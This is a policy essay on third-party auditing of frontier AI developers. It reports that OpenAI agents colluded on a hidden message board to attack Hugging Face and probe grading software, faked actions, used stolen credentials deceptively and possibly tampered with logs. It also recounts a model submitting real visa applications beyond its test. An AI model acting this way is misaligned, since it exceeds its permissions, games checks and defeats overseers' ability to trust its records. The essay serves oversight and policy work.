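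| Internal documents and staff | Who approved a release, what they knew and who objected | Whether the agents did what staff believed they did |
| Logs | Which agents ran, what they reached and which runs no monitor checked | What the model would do in a situation that hasn't come up |
| Weights and training records | What the model can do without its safeguards, and when a behaviour appeared in training | Whether managers will act on the result |

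The rows are not strictly cumulative. An auditor with a copy of the weights but no logs couldn't find out which passwords an agent read last night. It's better to start from the question and request the access needed to answer it.

Three of the five short questions for a supervisor in a hurry need logs: which agents ran, which runs no monitor checked, and what the last search for incidents found. Checking who last stopped something takes a log and an interview. Checking the best result on each dangerous-capability test takes the developer's own test records and, ideally, some queries by the auditor. A supervisor could therefore check most of the answers without access to the model weights, which developers most fear losing.

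### The limits of asking the model

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) makes the standard case against relying on queries alone. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a model and see its outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal calculations. The paper also argues for outside-the-box access, which covers the training methods, code, data and internal test results.

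White-box access makes an auditor's attacks much stronger. An auditor with only queries has to search largely by trial and error for wording that gets past the safeguards. With the weights, she can calculate how each small change to the input would affect the chance of a forbidden answer, keep the changes that raise it, and repeat. She can also *fine-tune* the model (train it a little further on new examples).

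Suppose an auditor asks a model 200 questions about making a dangerous virus, and it refuses them all. She then fine-tunes a copy to stop refusing, and the copy answers 120 correctly. The first test measured the model's willingness to help, and the second measured its knowledge. The second result is what matters if somebody steals the weights, because the thief can fine-tune the model too.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box tests and treats them as the minimum for an informative audit. Such tests provide concrete evidence about the actual system, work on any kind of model and let the auditor try situations that haven't happened yet. They also carry less risk than giving the auditor more access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, since the minimum can still be too little for a serious question.

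The 2024 paper is less convincing in its claim that query results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice. A model may behave differently in a test, and the auditor's version may lack the tools and the large computing budget that the developer gives its own agents. An auditor should therefore ask the developer to confirm in writing which version she is querying and how its setup differs from the one staff use.

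### Assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a way to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. It defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. The audit covers the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

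Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. As the levels rise, the auditor takes less for granted and examines more of the company. Level 1 reflects the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. Level 2, which uses more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements, is their near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Only at level 4 could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company, so no auditor can honestly offer that assurance today.

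They also want audit findings to expire when the conditions they depend on change. An auditor might write that a conclusion holds only while no agent in the test environment can reach the internet. If someone connects the environment in March, the conclusion expires then, even if the next audit isn't due until December.

The scheme is useful, but people may mistake an assurance level for a safety grade, even though a thorough level 2 audit could conclude that a company is dangerous. Some of the paper's more than 40 authors work for organisations that test or certify AI and would benefit from a rule requiring audits. This doesn't make the proposal wrong, but a legislator should know it. The top level addresses deception by the company, but after the incidents of summer 2026, an auditor also has to consider whether the company's agents have tampered with the evidence.

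### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face breach led to the most detailed public example of an outside review. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together and, at OpenAI's suggestion, whether the test itself had contributed.

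OpenAI provided:

- 1.2 million entries from the agents' improvised message board, which came to more than 70,000 messages and files
- about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs, including their *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting
- conversations with nine of its researchers
- free use of its models for the analysis, worth about $400,000

The investigators could not query the research model mainly responsible. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request any further data.

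They still established that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other used the message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The transcripts show agents taking part even after reasoning that the attack was outside their task. The agents' main aim seems to have been to find out how the grading software worked. Queries to a model couldn't have shown any of this, and interviews alone would have shown little because OpenAI's staff were still working out what had happened.

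The first set of transcripts was a poor basis for conclusions because OpenAI had picked about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion, which could easily miss agents that used the board without attacking anyone. After METR noted this weakness in its draft report, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a search for any use of the board. To check the new set, the investigators took 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, although parts of many transcripts were missing. METR could get more data only because OpenAI agreed, so an auditor's contract should include the right to come back for more.

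The material was far too long for three people to read. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens each, they would contain about two billion words, which would take one person about 65 years to read full-time. The investigators therefore delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, although that model had taken part in the incident. It made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A future investigation should use another company's model for at least part of the work and have people read a random sample of the transcripts.

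The investigators also couldn't be sure the records were intact. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions the agents had faked, apparently as small experiments. METR saw no agent succeed in deleting its logs but couldn't rule it out. Agents had administrator rights over the servers that held the message board by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board.

The agreed scope was the most serious limit. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gave the period covered as 7 to 13 July. METR says OpenAI set the start at 26 June, but almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The team could not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, how far the agents got into OpenAI's own systems or whether the planned remedies would work. A supervisor deciding whether to let OpenAI resume such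 tests would need those answers. OpenAI had engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was working as OpenAI's adviser.

People disagree about whether this counts as an independent investigation. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. METR took no payment apart from the free computing, but it admitted that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting and editing. On LessWrong, one commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued that no other industry would call such a report independent. Another thought it much better than having only OpenAI's account, which seems right because METR disclosed the investigation's limits in unusual detail and stood by its conclusions. Still, the first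 commenter's objection is a good reason not to make this arrangement the standard for future incidents.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing the investigations or at least reviewing them.

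### Who should do the checking

| Checker | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public supervisor | Can compel answers and act on them, if the law allows | Often lacks specialists and computing power |
| Licensed private auditor | Can hire specialists and compare several developers | Wants the client to renew the contract |
| Embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company | Sees problems as they happen | Depends on the company for access and may grow too close to its staff |
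| Internal audit | Knows the systems and is always there | Works for the company |

A supervisor with strong powers may lack the means to use them. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, puts the annual budget of the main US government testing centre at $15 million and that of the UK AI Security Institute at almost $90 million. METR's investigation used $400,000 worth of computing in six days. If the US centre spent its whole budget on computing, it could pay for about 37 such investigations a year.

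Private auditors could fill the gap, but the developer would normally choose and pay them. An auditor who finds serious problems may lose the next contract to a more lenient competitor. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. They also want an official body to oversee the auditors, like the one that inspects the auditors of US listed companies.

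These rules would help, but METR's experience suggests that money is only part of the problem. An evaluator who charges nothing still needs the developer's goodwill to get access again. The NAIC's model law for insurance has a better arrangement, under which the state can hire outside actuaries and accountants to examine an insurer and bill the insurer for their work. A supervisor of frontier developers could do the same, so that the developer would pay for the audit but couldn't choose the auditor, narrow the scope or end the contract.

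The other checkers would still be useful. Internal auditors are in the best position to compare the agent inventory with the computing records every week, and an embedded evaluator might notice an improvised message board in May. Both should be able to contact the supervisor without the company's permission, because otherwise they may find the problem and be unable to tell anyone who can act on it.

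### Laws and pledges

US policy has moved quickly towards outside audits, though mostly through promises. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The accord has four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

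According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the external auditor assesses whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". This is a weak test if the company decides how they are intended to operate. An auditor at OpenAI in June could have found that every monitor worked as intended on the runs it covered, yet missed the cybersecurity tests that had no monitor. The auditor should also assess whether the controls are sufficient.

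The accord also sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and Delo notes that it contains no duty to notify regulators. In early December the companies and the chairs of Trump's AI task force agreed to deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The deadline for hiring external safety auditors was the end of the month. A company starting from nothing can sign a contract in four weeks, but it would struggle to agree on deep access in that time.

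Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also committed his company to embedded evaluators in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The value of these pledges depends on who selects the evaluators, which systems they can open without asking, whether they can publish, and who can remove them. An auditor should request these terms in writing.

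*California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom has signed two bills on AI auditors and ordered state agencies to fast-track them. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations that assess AI models and systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

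The two laws seem to prepare a market for audits without requiring frontier developers to buy them, because mandatory testing is among the further proposals that Newsom released on 18 November, which are still recommendations. Under those proposals, the state would set baseline standards and could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and developers would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment.

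Illinois's SB 315 is more direct and requires annual independent audits from 2028. The fixed schedule prevents a developer from putting off an audit until a convenient time. But models and agents' permissions change much faster, so a yearly audit works best for matters that change slowly, such as who can stop a training run. Brundage and colleagues suggest combining these periodic reviews with automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest and extra reviews after major changes or serious incidents.

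Australia may go further than the US states. After the Medicare portal break-in, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review and promised a new AI safety regulator, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. It has agreed only to consider requiring developers to allow independent assessments of their models.

### Trade secrets and the security of the evidence

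Developers have good reasons to restrict access. A transcript can reveal how a company trains its models, and a detailed account of a break-in can help the next attacker. If an auditor takes a copy of the weights off-site, someone could steal them from there too.

The easiest solution is to let the auditor examine the evidence where the developer keeps it. Casper and colleagues described tools that would let an auditor run white-box tests remotely without downloading the weights. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest AI-written summaries of material that is too sensitive to share, but these are riskier because METR found that such summaries can make bad behaviour look harmless. Auditors who use summaries should be able to compare a random sample with the originals.

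Developers may also restrict what auditors publish. METR's private report to OpenAI included over 100 direct extracts from the agents' chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. METR stated at the top of the public version that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. Every public audit report should include such a statement, because readers can't judge a redaction without knowing whether the auditor objected to it. The supervisor should receive the full version.

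### Should developers get protection for owning up?

Even an auditor with good access will miss incidents that nobody points out, so supervisors also depend on developers to report them. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic itself reported to the government. During a test, one of its models had to complete a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August.

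After Anthropic disclosed this in October, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, said developers must disclose incidents immediately. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated."

A month later the task force changed its approach. At a meeting on 12 November, officials recommended that agencies limit regulatory liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, and possibly longer (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). An unnamed official told Eastland that the existing standards might be outdated and discourage companies from sharing information.

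It is unclear whom this would protect. Eastland reports that the aim was to get AI companies to report critical incidents. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes a discussion about encouraging critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, also describes relief for the companies under attack. Under the last two accounts, Hugging Face would clearly benefit in the Hugging Face case, but OpenAI might not. Protecting a victim that had reasonable defences is much easier to justify than protecting the company whose agents broke in.

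The best argument for protecting developers from penalties when they report problems is that they often hold the only evidence. If an honest report leads to a fine and staying silent usually goes unnoticed, the company's lawyers will advise against reporting, or will approve only a report so careful that nobody learns from it. US aviation has offered limited protection for decades. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to a programme run by NASA can avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. Engineers at other developers could also fix a weakness sooner if they heard about it within days.

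However, a developer that expects to be forgiven has less reason to spend money on prevention. The people whose data an agent copied would also see the company escape a penalty just by admitting it. Protection may not be necessary, since Anthropic reported the visa applications before the task force had proposed any. But according to CNA, other disclosures often came weeks or months after the event, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered it.

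The November proposal might also change developers' behaviour less than its supporters hope. Limits on federal enforcement would not by themselves stop a company from suing a developer whose agent damaged its systems, or stop California from penalising the developer under state law. If developers mainly fear lawsuits, they will still be reluctant to write down what went wrong.

A narrow safe harbour, meaning protection that depends on certain conditions, would be worth trying. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends a pilot, together with compulsory reporting of near misses and independent investigation of serious incidents. California officials have said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, so a safe harbour on its own would leave even a major break-in to the developer's discretion. (Brundage and colleagues also propose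 safe harbours, but theirs would protect researchers and auditors who test models in good faith.)

A supervisor could agree not to use a developer's report as the basis for a fine if the developer sent it within, say, 72 hours of discovering the incident, told the people affected and corrected any errors. The protection should not cover recklessness, false statements or harm to people outside the company, and the supervisor should still be able to order a fix. To qualify, the developer should also have to keep the logs. GovAI wants rules on which data developers must preserve, because an investigator who arrives after the logs are gone can do little more than accept the developer's account of what happened.
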